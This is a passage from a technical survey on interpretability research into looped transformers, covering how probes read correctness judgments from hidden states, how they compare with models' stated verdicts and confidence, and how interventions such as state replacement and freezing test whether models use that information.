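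A model can also settle without being confident in one answer. Kohli and colleagues tried stopping their models when the output probabilities hardly changed from one loop to the next. This was often too early, because the probabilities were still spread over several answers. Requiring the model to be confident as well worked better. A state that has nearly stopped changing can also start changing more again. After TRM solved a puzzle, the changes to its state shrank to 3% of the state's size per update within five updates, then grew to 10%.

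### Decoding and re-encoding at loop boundaries

Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so each loop has to convert its results into a form that the output weights can decode. The next loop appears to convert them back. Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer while Ouro answered science questions. In the later loops, accuracy fell in the early layers and recovered towards the end.

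Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested whether a concept can cross this boundary in a linear form. They measured how a small change in one hidden state affects a later one and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(earlier).

Multiplying an earlier state by J gives a linear estimate of what it contributes to the later one. Unlike the tuned lens, J comes from the model's own computation and requires no trained decoder.

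The test used a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, so the model had to infer "Italy" without seeing the word. In Ouro-2.6B, loop 1 contained only literal associations such as footwear, while the middle layers of loops 2 and 3 both represented Italy. The linear map carried the representation of Italy from the middle of a loop to its end, but not from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3.

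A map across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, preserved the signal for Italy, although it reproduced the later state less accurately overall than Ouro's map did. Distance alone therefore does not explain the failure in Ouro. Across Ouro's boundary, the signal for Italy in the mapped state was about a tenth as strong as in the later state, while the mapped state kept 27% to 46% of its overall size.

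Wang and Reid conclude that each loop rebuilds the concept from the previous loop's output. When they removed the direction for one concept from loop 2, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct, which suggests that later loops restored what was missing. When they removed ten directions, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct, so the later loops cannot rebuild everything.

A newly fitted probe might still work after the boundary, since Italy was readable on both sides. The boundary test also followed only one concept from one riddle, and an average linear map can miss a route that depends on the text. Kirin's ranking probes could be moved from loop 2 to loop 4 with almost no loss of accuracy. The boundary result and Kirin's result can both hold if each loop takes the information apart and then rebuilds it in the same form at the same layer. Probe accuracy would then fall only if the rebuilding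 were incomplete.

Huginn has no such conversion between loops. When it was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the answer, Tokyo, became readable by loop 2 or 3 and stayed readable through the last of the 16 loops. Each linear map worked for only about two loops, so Wang and Reid needed a series of maps to follow the answer.

Huginn keeps an answer such as Tokyo readable by computing it again from the prompt on every loop, not by storing it in its state. When the researchers stopped supplying the prompt from the eighth loop onward, the median rank of the correct answer among all possible tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and soon afterwards to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they switched to another prompt partway through, the final output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. Ouro cannot recompute its answers from the prompt in this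 way.

### Intermediate results that fade after use

A model may also lose intermediate results because it no longer needs them, as with the nodes it has already passed in *Inside the Loop*. Massoli and colleagues found this loss in a fact-chaining model from Kohli and colleagues that was trained with a varying number of loops, but not in a second model that was always trained with six.

The probes combined the hidden states from all positions in the chain, so information moving between those positions does not fully explain the fading. The model with turnover was also faster, reaching 80% accuracy on six-step chains by loop 2 and on twelve-step chains by loop 5, compared with loops 4 and 6 for the other model. Discarding old results might free space for new ones, but the faster model had also trained on chains of up to 22 steps instead of 13, which could explain its speed.

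Massoli and colleagues therefore trained three new models with each method and compared them after the same 13-step stage. Varying the number of loops now made the models at most one loop faster on short chains and up to one loop slower on the longest. This comparison measured only speed and didn't test whether earlier entities stayed readable, so the cause of the turnover is still unclear.

The turnover is compatible with the finding that a random number of training loops helps models keep their answers, because training scored only the final answer in both cases. The state-machine models trained with random loop counts kept 97.9% of their last answers at loop 64, but had all 32 answers right only 29.6% of the time. Training at varying depths rewards keeping the final answer but does not directly reward keeping the steps that led to it. Turnover may therefore be another result of training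 that does not reward retention.

Information about the question can fade too. Massoli and colleagues studied models trained on invented biographies and measured how much of the variation in hidden states depended on which person the text was about. After subtracting a chance baseline, this share fell from 81–83% at the first loop to 66–76% at the last. Over the same loops, the share associated with the correct answer rose to between 5% and 17%. The person's identity still accounted for most of the variation, but its decline could lower the accuracy of any probe that uses clues about the question to predict a label.

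### Which mechanisms could explain the decline in Ouro

None of these experiments tested a mechanism on Chen and colleagues' task, in which newly fitted probes classified finished answers by safety or correctness. Each mechanism would explain a different part of the decline.

The explanation that the model is running past its trained depth has the strongest support in Ouro itself, but it applies mainly to loops 5 to 8. It also fits poorly with the model's stated verdicts, which improved with more loops, because a general breakdown should have harmed them too. The reasoning-tuned models' falling accuracy on prompts is better evidence for a decline within the first four loops, although it concerns next-token prediction.

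Training may not reward Ouro for retaining a judgment of correctness at any depth. The next token often does not depend on whether the preceding solution is correct, so a judgment that forms at loop 2 could fade by loop 4 without increasing training error much. One could test this by training a copy of Ouro to predict correctness at randomly chosen loops and checking whether probe accuracy still declines.

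Re-encoding at loop boundaries is a weaker explanation, because Chen and colleagues trained their probes on the states at each setting. Re-encoding would lower accuracy only if it made the label harder to recover with any linear probe, or if some of the information was lost each time.

Turnover could explain why the probes became less accurate while the verdicts improved, if the probes relied partly on intermediate results or clues about the question that later faded. But the evidence for turnover comes from small models whose intermediate steps are known, and nobody has identified the corresponding steps in Ouro's judgments of safety or mathematics.

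Researchers could use existing data to begin separating these explanations. The data released from tests of Ouro-1.4B at up to 20 loops include hidden states from every loop and records of which answers were correct. Tracking each answer across loops would show whether a judgment readable at loop 2 is still readable at loop 4, and how much of the decline begins only after the trained depth.

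## Probes compared with asking the model

A probe can judge answers more accurately than the model does when asked. Much of this gap can arise because the model answers YES too often, even if it ranks answers well, and because the probe has usually trained on thousands of labelled examples that the model never saw. Researchers often conclude instead that the model has knowledge that its answers don't reflect.

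### The ordering argument

Chen and colleagues define three accuracies. Solving accuracy is the probability that the model's answer to a task is correct. Self-verification accuracy is the probability that the model's verdict on an answer, given in words, is right. Readout accuracy is the probability that a classifier's verdict, computed from the hidden state at some layer, is right. They argue that the best achievable values come in this order:

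best solving ≤ best self-verification ≤ best readout.

For the first inequality, suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems. It can check an answer by solving the problem again and saying "correct" only if the two results match. Whenever the second attempt is right, the verdict is right, because a match means the first answer was correct and a mismatch means it was wrong. Self-verification is therefore at least 60% accurate, and it can be more accurate because the verdict is also right when both results are wrong but different. The argument applies only to problems with one correct result that the model can compare, so it does not cover judgments such as whether a reply is safe.

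The second inequality holds because a classifier that can be any function of any layer's state could compute the model's verdict the same way the model does.

Neither inequality has to hold for measured accuracies. Unlike the ideal probe, a real one is usually linear, reads one layer, is trained on limited data and often uses a state from before the question. The best values in the formula are also taken over models, answers and prompts, so they are not three measurements of one model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering may not appear for a fixed model and fixed prompts.

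A model that reasons before giving its verdict can match a probe's accuracy. In the experiments of Villuri and colleagues, a linear probe on Qwen3-0.6B classified logical conclusions with 89.8% accuracy from states computed without any written reasoning. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens first, its own verdicts were 90.2% accurate. Writing out its reasoning gave the model more computation than had gone into the probed states.

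The argument also makes a probe's advantage less surprising, because with enough labelled data, new weights fitted to a hidden state should usually do better than weights the model learned for predicting text in general. The size and source of the advantage still need explaining.

### Knowledge as the ranking of answers

The most detailed case for a large gap comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score computed from the model ranks possible answers. For one question,

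K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

K resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question, so separating easy questions from hard ones does not raise K.

Gekhman and colleagues compare "external" scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an "internal" score from a linear probe. If the probe has a higher average K than every external score, they say that the model has **hidden knowledge**. They used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second adjusts this for length by taking the geometric mean per token. The third, **P(True)**, comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct. Their prompt offered the letter A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", so with z for the output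 scores,

P(True) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B))).

The difference z_A − z_B is the answer margin. P(True) always rises with the margin, so the two rank answers identically.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, which happened for 64% of the questions, they added it.

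One of the questions used to test Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Same, adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
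| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. P(True) ranks the correct answer higher in five of them. It scores "Volvo Buses" above three incorrect answers and level with the fourth, "BMW Group", and a tie does not count. It scores "Volvo" above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

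Yet with a cutoff of 0.5, the probe would be no better than P(True) at classifying these six answers as right or wrong. It would reject all six and be right about four. P(True) would accept every answer except "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", and would also be right about four. The probe therefore looks perfect here when measured by ranking but mediocre when measured by yes-or-no accuracy.

Across all the questions, the probe had a higher K than any external score for each of the three models on each of the four kinds of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70, and it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them.

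For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct. This limits the probe's practical use. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual single answer. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

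Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions that the model could answer, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, both sampled from the model. They wanted the probe to learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, not to detect whether the model knew the topic. But they trained it on 2,000 labelled questions about the same four kinds of fact, while P(True) used none. The gap between the probe and P(True) therefore reflects both information that P(True) misses and the benefit of training on the task.

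### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues offer the strongest alternative account of hidden knowledge. Most of the information that a probe finds may already be in the model's output scores. Their small model answered YES to all 1,200 questions about logical conclusions, so its answers did not show which conclusions were valid. But the margin between its YES and NO scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe.

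The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and here it always was, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff from zero to about 2.93, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They fitted the cutoff on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

Setting the cutoff at the median margin gave the same 81% accuracy and required no labels for individual conclusions, only the knowledge that half of them were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 82%, mostly by shifting the margins. Their average fell to almost exactly zero, while their AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893.

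The right cutoff depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 120 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order. In the 90 with meaningful words as labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A cutoff fitted on one wording worked only partly on others.

In the other 30 combinations, the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, B if the conclusion followed and A if it did not. With one option order, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, which changing the cutoff cannot fix. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters for P(True), so confusion about the letters might explain part of their gap, although they used the more natural order.

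For a model whose answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Case | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cutoff, or examples in the prompt |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

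The small model is mainly miscalibrated, with a smaller concealed part. At larger sizes, the concealed part almost disappears.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
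| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. A researcher who compared only the free replies with the probe would have found a gap unrelated to hidden judgments.

The small remaining gap can still be useful. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 questions incorrectly, and a probe trained on other logical structures was right on 63% of them.

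A misplaced cutoff cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K depends only on ranking. Their gap corresponds to the difference between the probe and the margin in the last row of the table. That difference was tiny for an 8-billion-parameter model judging logic, but in their tests P(True) was 14% behind the probe in a Llama model of the same size, and further behind in Gemma. The tasks may account for this, since a logic question supplies all the premises, while the factual questions required the model to recall obscure facts from its weights. K was also well below 1, which left more room for a probe to improve the ranking.

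### Mazes and free text

Villuri and colleagues' probe partly detected plausibility. A probe on states from the candidate conclusion without the premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions sounded odd. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, this probe's AUROC fell to 0.592, while the probe with the premises still had 0.915. The full probe therefore detected something about the logic, but its overall score overstates how much.

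They built a second task to remove such clues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must judge whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is right. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues classify as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model seems to have worked out some short paths, and the probe recovered more of the result than the margin did. The result for long paths is a useful check on the method, because the probe did not greatly outperform the margin where the model could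 not do the task.

Most earlier claims of hidden knowledge concern answers that a model writes freely. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the logical conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted which conclusions were correct at least as well as a probe of the hidden states did. With labels based on matching keywords, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe 0.856. With stricter labels from two language-model judges, the text features reached 0.947 on the 4-billion-parameter model and the probe 0.818.

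These models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were visible in the text. The result shows that a probe's success on such answers is weak evidence that the hidden states contain a judgment of correctness, though they may still contain one. This objection applies less to Gekhman and colleagues' comparison, where the answers are short names and are compared only with other answers to the same question.

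### Probes on reasoning traces

Models trained to reason at length often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each reasoning trace wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. They used a language model to extract the answer from each part and label it correct or incorrect, then trained a small classifier to predict this label from the last-layer state at the end of the part. When they searched over classifier sizes, they often ended up with a linear probe.

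On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.84 on two sets of math problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. They transferred well between the two math sets, but a classifier trained on GSM8K, one of those sets, scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model early. When the probe gave an intermediate answer a probability of at least 0.85, they ended the reasoning and kept that answer. This used about 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts was about 5 points less accurate for a similar number of tokens.

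They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. The saving shows that much of the later reasoning was unnecessary. But they did not interrupt the model to ask whether its current answer was right, so the experiment cannot show that the probe detected something the model would not have reported. Continued reasoning is weak evidence that the model would have said no, since training may have rewarded it for rechecking answers it already scored as likely to be correct.

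### Probes compared with stated confidence

A model can also give its confidence as a number, such as "85%". **Calibration** measures whether such numbers match reality: of the answers given 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher groups answers into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

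where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. When the model stated about 93% confidence, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe on its hidden states. But the two separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 for stated confidence and 0.756 for the probe. The probe improved calibration without improving the ranking of forecasts, much as a new cutoff improved Villuri and colleagues' small model.

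That probe was not linear, because it multiplied features of the hidden states together. On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, a linear readout of the averaged states had an ECE of 0.054, against 0.287 for stated confidence. The readout also seemed to rank forecasts better. After the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, its AUROC advantage was 0.055, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111. On the larger GLM-4.5-Air, a clear ranking advantage of 0.110 remained.

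A model's stated confidence can be slightly better calibrated than a probe. Sarfati and colleagues also tested a model trained to give calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. After they adjusted its stated confidence with a fitted curve, its ECE on new competitions was 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe still ranked answers better than any of the alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865.

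*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes beat stated confidence in three subject areas. It also reports that the probes were generally better calibrated on states from after the model had written its solution than on states from before.

### Training a model to state its probe's confidence

If models state their confidence poorly because they weren't trained well to do it, better training should narrow the gap between stated confidence and probes. Xi, Zhang and colleagues tested this on factual questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026). They trained a linear probe on a reasoning model's hidden state just before it writes its answer, to predict whether the answer will be correct. They then sampled the model's reasoning, replaced each confidence figure in it with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the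 same model on the edited texts.

The table shows the ECE for Qwen3-14B. The probe and all the adjustments used the TriviaQA question set, and the last column gives the average ECE across three other sets. For the probe, this average is calculated from its separate results on those sets.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
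| Same, adjusted with a fitted curve | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Classifier on visible features and token probabilities | 0.042 | 0.332 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Model trained on the probe's scores | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Model trained on its measured accuracy per question | 0.093 | 0.227 |

On familiar questions, rescaling the model's stated confidence with a fitted curve made it as well calibrated as the probe. On the other question sets, rescaling removed only half of the calibration error, while training the model on the probe's scores removed about four-fifths. Training also improved how well the model's confidence ranked its answers, raising AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.825 to 0.928. A rising curve cannot do this because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

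Training on the probe's scores worked better than training on the share of sampled answers that were correct, even though that share is the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information already in the hidden states. The fine-tuned model's success shows that the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model states depends heavily on training. It does not show that the original model could have stated the same confidence with a better prompt, because fine-tuning changed the model.

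Xi and colleagues' probe mainly identified which questions the model could answer. Among sampled answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650, and choosing the highest-scoring answer worked about as well as a majority vote. Gekhman and colleagues' probe was better at comparing such answers, perhaps because it read the model's state after a specific answer and was trained on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. Neither Xi and colleagues' probe nor the trained model could detect firm misconceptions. When a model chose the same wrong option in every ordering of a multiple-choice question, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

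### A trained probe and an untrained question

Most of these comparisons give the probe thousands of labelled examples but give the model only an instruction. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It classifies user requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or other processing, and whether they change anything in the world. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on 1,600 labelled requests got all three right for 94.0% of test requests, compared with 68.0% for the model itself when given the definitions and four examples.

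But a classifier that used only words and short letter sequences, trained on the same 1,600 requests, reached 86.0% without access to the model. That is 18 of the 26 points by which the probe beat the model's answers. Labelled examples are a good way to learn the conventions behind the categories, such as treating "find a hotel" as changing nothing even if a booking is likely to follow. The other 8 points are better evidence that the hidden states helped. The probe's lead over the text classifiers was larger on requests with deliberately misleading wording, where it scored 60% and they scored 36% to 39%. Choo and colleagues caution that the gap between the probe and the model's answers describes their test conditions, and that other prompts or training might close it.

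Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already raised the problem and tried to correct it in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared linear probes with the answers of two older models on three sets of questions. The probes did better in every comparison, by about 1 to 21 points. To make the training more equal, they then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT2-XL, on correct question–answer pairs, which mostly removed the probe's advantage. The fine-tuned model's answers were better than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims, but worse by 1.7 points on general yes-or-no questions.

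This result does not always hold. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) found that fine-tuning or calibrating models helped them judge word meanings, but they were still less accurate than a probe. The outcome may depend on how much training the model receives and whether the answer format suits it.

Probes and answers can also make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues combined the two with a weighted average:

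combined probability = λ · (probe's probability) + (1 − λ) · (model's probability).

They chose λ on separate examples. On science questions with the larger model, GPT-J, the model alone was 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. So a probe can be more accurate on average than the model's answers and still miss some of the information in them. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong come closest to the popular idea of a model hiding what it knows. They were common on only one of the three sets.

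A model may nevertheless have separate signals for a judgment and for what it will say about that judgment. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one set of probes to predict what models knew about whether a mathematics problem was solvable and another to predict what they would say about it. Both sets performed well above chance, and the probes for what the models would say were more accurate in every model. The two sets' directions had little in common. This difference does not prove that the models store two separate judgments, because two noisy probes can point in different directions even when they detect much the same information.

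### A fair comparison

A fair test should use the same answers and labels for every method, and should include answers the model wrote itself. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated a well-known experiment on detecting false statements and largely confirmed its results, but found that classifiers trained on hidden states generalised poorly to more realistic statements generated by the model.

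A researcher who fits a cutoff for the probe should also fit one for the model's margin. Cutoffs matter for trained classifiers too. In Servedio and colleagues' replication, tuning one classifier's cutoff raised its accuracy from 64% to 73%, and the best cutoff was 0.89 rather than the usual 0.5.

The margin is the most informative baseline because it distinguishes a poor ranking from a poor cutoff. Recording it takes almost no extra work when the researcher already has access to the hidden states. A probe on the final state at the position where the model gives its verdict is also useful, since it differs from the margin only in that its weights are fitted to the task.

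Equal supervision is harder to arrange because the methods differ in how many numbers they can adjust: a cutoff has one, a probe on Ouro has 2,049, and fine-tuning can change billions. Researchers can still give each method the same labelled examples and report how its score changes with the number of examples. A text classifier trained on the same examples shows how much can be learned from them without the model. The difficulty controls described earlier also apply here.

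| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Free reply and forced YES or NO | Problems with the format of the reply |
| Forced YES or NO and margin with fitted cutoff | A misplaced cutoff |
| Margin and probe on the same final state, by AUROC | Output weights that miss part of the judgment |
| Probe on the final state and probe on an earlier layer | Information that is easier to read before the output |
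| Text classifier and probe, same labels | What the hidden states add to the visible text |
| Fine-tuned model and probe, same labels | What remains after equal training |

Researchers also need to word the question in several ways, because a single prompt can put every margin on the same side of zero. To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two methods' scores, they can use the bootstrap over questions described earlier.

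No published test of Ouro meets these conditions. Chen and colleagues scored its verdicts by accuracy and F1, which both depend on the cutoff, so the scores could have risen with added loops only because the margins moved closer to zero. Measuring the margin's AUROC after each loop would show whether Ouro became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones or just gave the same verdict to both less often.

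## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can read information that a model has never learned to use. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 a list of nine sentences and added a large vector to the hidden states of one of them. Before the model was trained, a linear probe at the last token identified the altered sentence 37% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Even with random weights, attention had carried traces of the vector to later tokens.

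In a trained model, a probe may also read something other than what its label suggests. Researchers often take a readable final answer as a sign that the model has already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by probing Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model's written reasoning first named a wrong candidate, a probe for that candidate was 96.6% accurate, but a probe for the final answer was only 22.1% accurate, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. One token before the model wrote its final answer, accuracy for that answer was 85.7%, which could reflect the coming word rather than an earlier decision. The pattern did not hold in a test with another model, task and type of probe, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

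A wrong answer does not show that the model did not use the information either. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that found the correct answer 73.9% of the time on questions the model had answered wrongly, and interprets this to mean that the information was present but not used. But the information may have reached the model's output scores, as it did in Villuri and colleagues' small model that answered YES to every question.

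### Changing the hidden state

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change a hidden state and measure the effect on later computation. The table shows four ways to do this. Its examples use a hidden state h = (3, 1), a probe direction w = (1, 0), and a donor state (−2, 5) from another input.

| Intervention | New state | Example | What an effect shows | What no effect leaves open |
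|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the part along w | h + ((h_donor − h)·w)w | (−2, 1) | This part can redirect later computation | The model may use another copy, or later layers may restore the original |
| Remove w | h − (h·w)w | (0, 1) | The model is sensitive to losing this direction | The same information may lie along other directions |
| Add w with strength α = 2 | h + αw | (5, 1) | The direction can influence the output | The strength, layer or direction may be wrong |
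| Freeze the state | h stays the same on later loops | (3, 1) on every later loop | Later computation needs further updates to the state | Later computation may not use this state at all |

Researchers can also replace the whole state, or its components along many directions at once. All these tests need controls, because any large change to a hidden state can damage the output. A common control is to make a change of the same size along random directions.

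### Replacing a state

Zhou and colleagues used their state-machine task, in which each answer has a known correct continuation. They paired inputs that had the same rule table and the same symbols after the eighth, but had reached different states by the eighth symbol. At loop 8, they copied the hidden vector for that symbol from the first input's run into the second's. If the model used that vector, the second run should continue from the first input's state.

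In 237 of 256 pairs, the other input's continuation differed from the original, so a model that ignored the swap would fail on them. Each of ten models followed the other input's continuation on all 237 pairs, with every state and output correct at the next 24 positions. Replacing one vector of 128 numbers was therefore enough to redirect the rest of the computation. The test does not show which part of the vector mattered, because the researchers replaced all of it.

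Massoli and colleagues made a narrower replacement in a model that answers questions by chaining ten stored facts. Their linear probes could identify the entity the model had reached. They used the probes' weights for all 200 entities to find the directions that distinguish one entity from another, which span 199 of the state's 768 dimensions. At one token, they replaced only the part of the state along those directions with the corresponding part from another question, where the model had reached a different entity but had the same steps remaining.

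The table shows how often the model then gave the answer that followed from the donor's entity.

| Loop of the replacement | Entity directions only | Whole state | Random directions, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

Replacing the probe-defined part was nearly as effective as replacing everything. One loop later, the next two entities in the donor's chain were usually readable too. After a replacement at any of the first four loops, the donor's final answer almost never appeared before loop 5. This suggests that the model worked through the remaining steps from the new entity rather than copying an answer already present in the donor's state.

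A quarter of the state could still carry much more than the entity's identity, so Massoli and colleagues also used donors that had reached the same entity by a different route. The model kept its original answer in 99.57% to 99.87% of these cases, so the two versions of the entity were almost interchangeable. All of these results come from a single trained model. Jiang also cites 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues, which found that replacing part of a state can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. A successful replacement therefore shows that the model can use the information, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

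### Freezing a state

Some looped models save computation by halting individual tokens early. The Universal Transformer, for example, copies a halted token's state unchanged to all later steps. This works only if later tokens can still use the frozen state. Zhou and colleagues tested the earliest possible stopping point by freezing each token's state at the first loop where its answer was readable.

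They did this even in models that had learned to retain answers well. Accuracy on the last answer fell from 100% to 4.1% in models trained on randomly chosen positions, and to 6.3% in models trained with random numbers of loops. Waiting two more loops before freezing raised it to 99.8% and 87.2%, respectively. After four more loops, freezing was harmless in both groups.

The answers were already correct when the researchers froze the states. In a control that saved each prediction outside the model at the same moment and left the hidden states unchanged, at least 99.8% of the last answers stayed correct. But the frozen states failed as inputs to later positions. In models trained only on the last position, a single missed update at the first position lowered accuracy at the third to 68%, and errors then accumulated along the sequence.

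A maze-solving network that Arpit Bansal and colleagues had trained to keep its solutions behaved in much the same way. It normally solved all 32 test mazes. When Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel as soon as its answer settled, the network solved none. It solved 28 when they waited two more steps before freezing, and all 32 when they waited four.

Two states can be equally readable even if the model can't use them equally well. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues inserted a vector from another run at loop 20 and reset the next position to its own state from loop 16. The next answer matched the other run 94.6% of the time when the inserted vector came from loop 16, but 26.3% when it came from loop 20, about the same as with the reset alone. In models trained on every position, the output weights could read the correct answer from both vectors in every case.

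The cause is unknown. These models have no explicit signal for a token's position or for the current loop, so the changing state may also carry information about both that later positions use. Freezing the state would then disrupt that information as well as the answer.

### Removing a direction

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent puzzle solver with 27 million parameters. By the final step, linear probes could detect features such as violations of Sudoku's rules with about 90% accuracy. Removing the probes' directions had no more effect than removing random directions.

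Larger interventions had clear effects. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. In mazes, probes could read path information from both states. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onward, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step. High probe accuracy therefore did not show which state the model depended on at a given time.

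Rodrigues and Kang conclude that what a probe reads does not identify the model's mechanism. But finding no effect from removing the probes' directions is weak evidence that the model does not use the information. Jiang's newly fitted probes could read the label just as well after one direction was removed, so the model may still have access to it.

Jiang therefore used **iterative nullspace projection**, which removes a probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats. The process stops when no linear probe beats chance or when it reaches a limit, which was 100 directions for the small models. The researcher then removes all the collected directions while the model runs. Yanai Elazar and colleagues had used this method in 2021 to test whether language models need particular information. Jiang added a comparison with the same number of random directions and measured the damage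 as

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (normal accuracy − chance).

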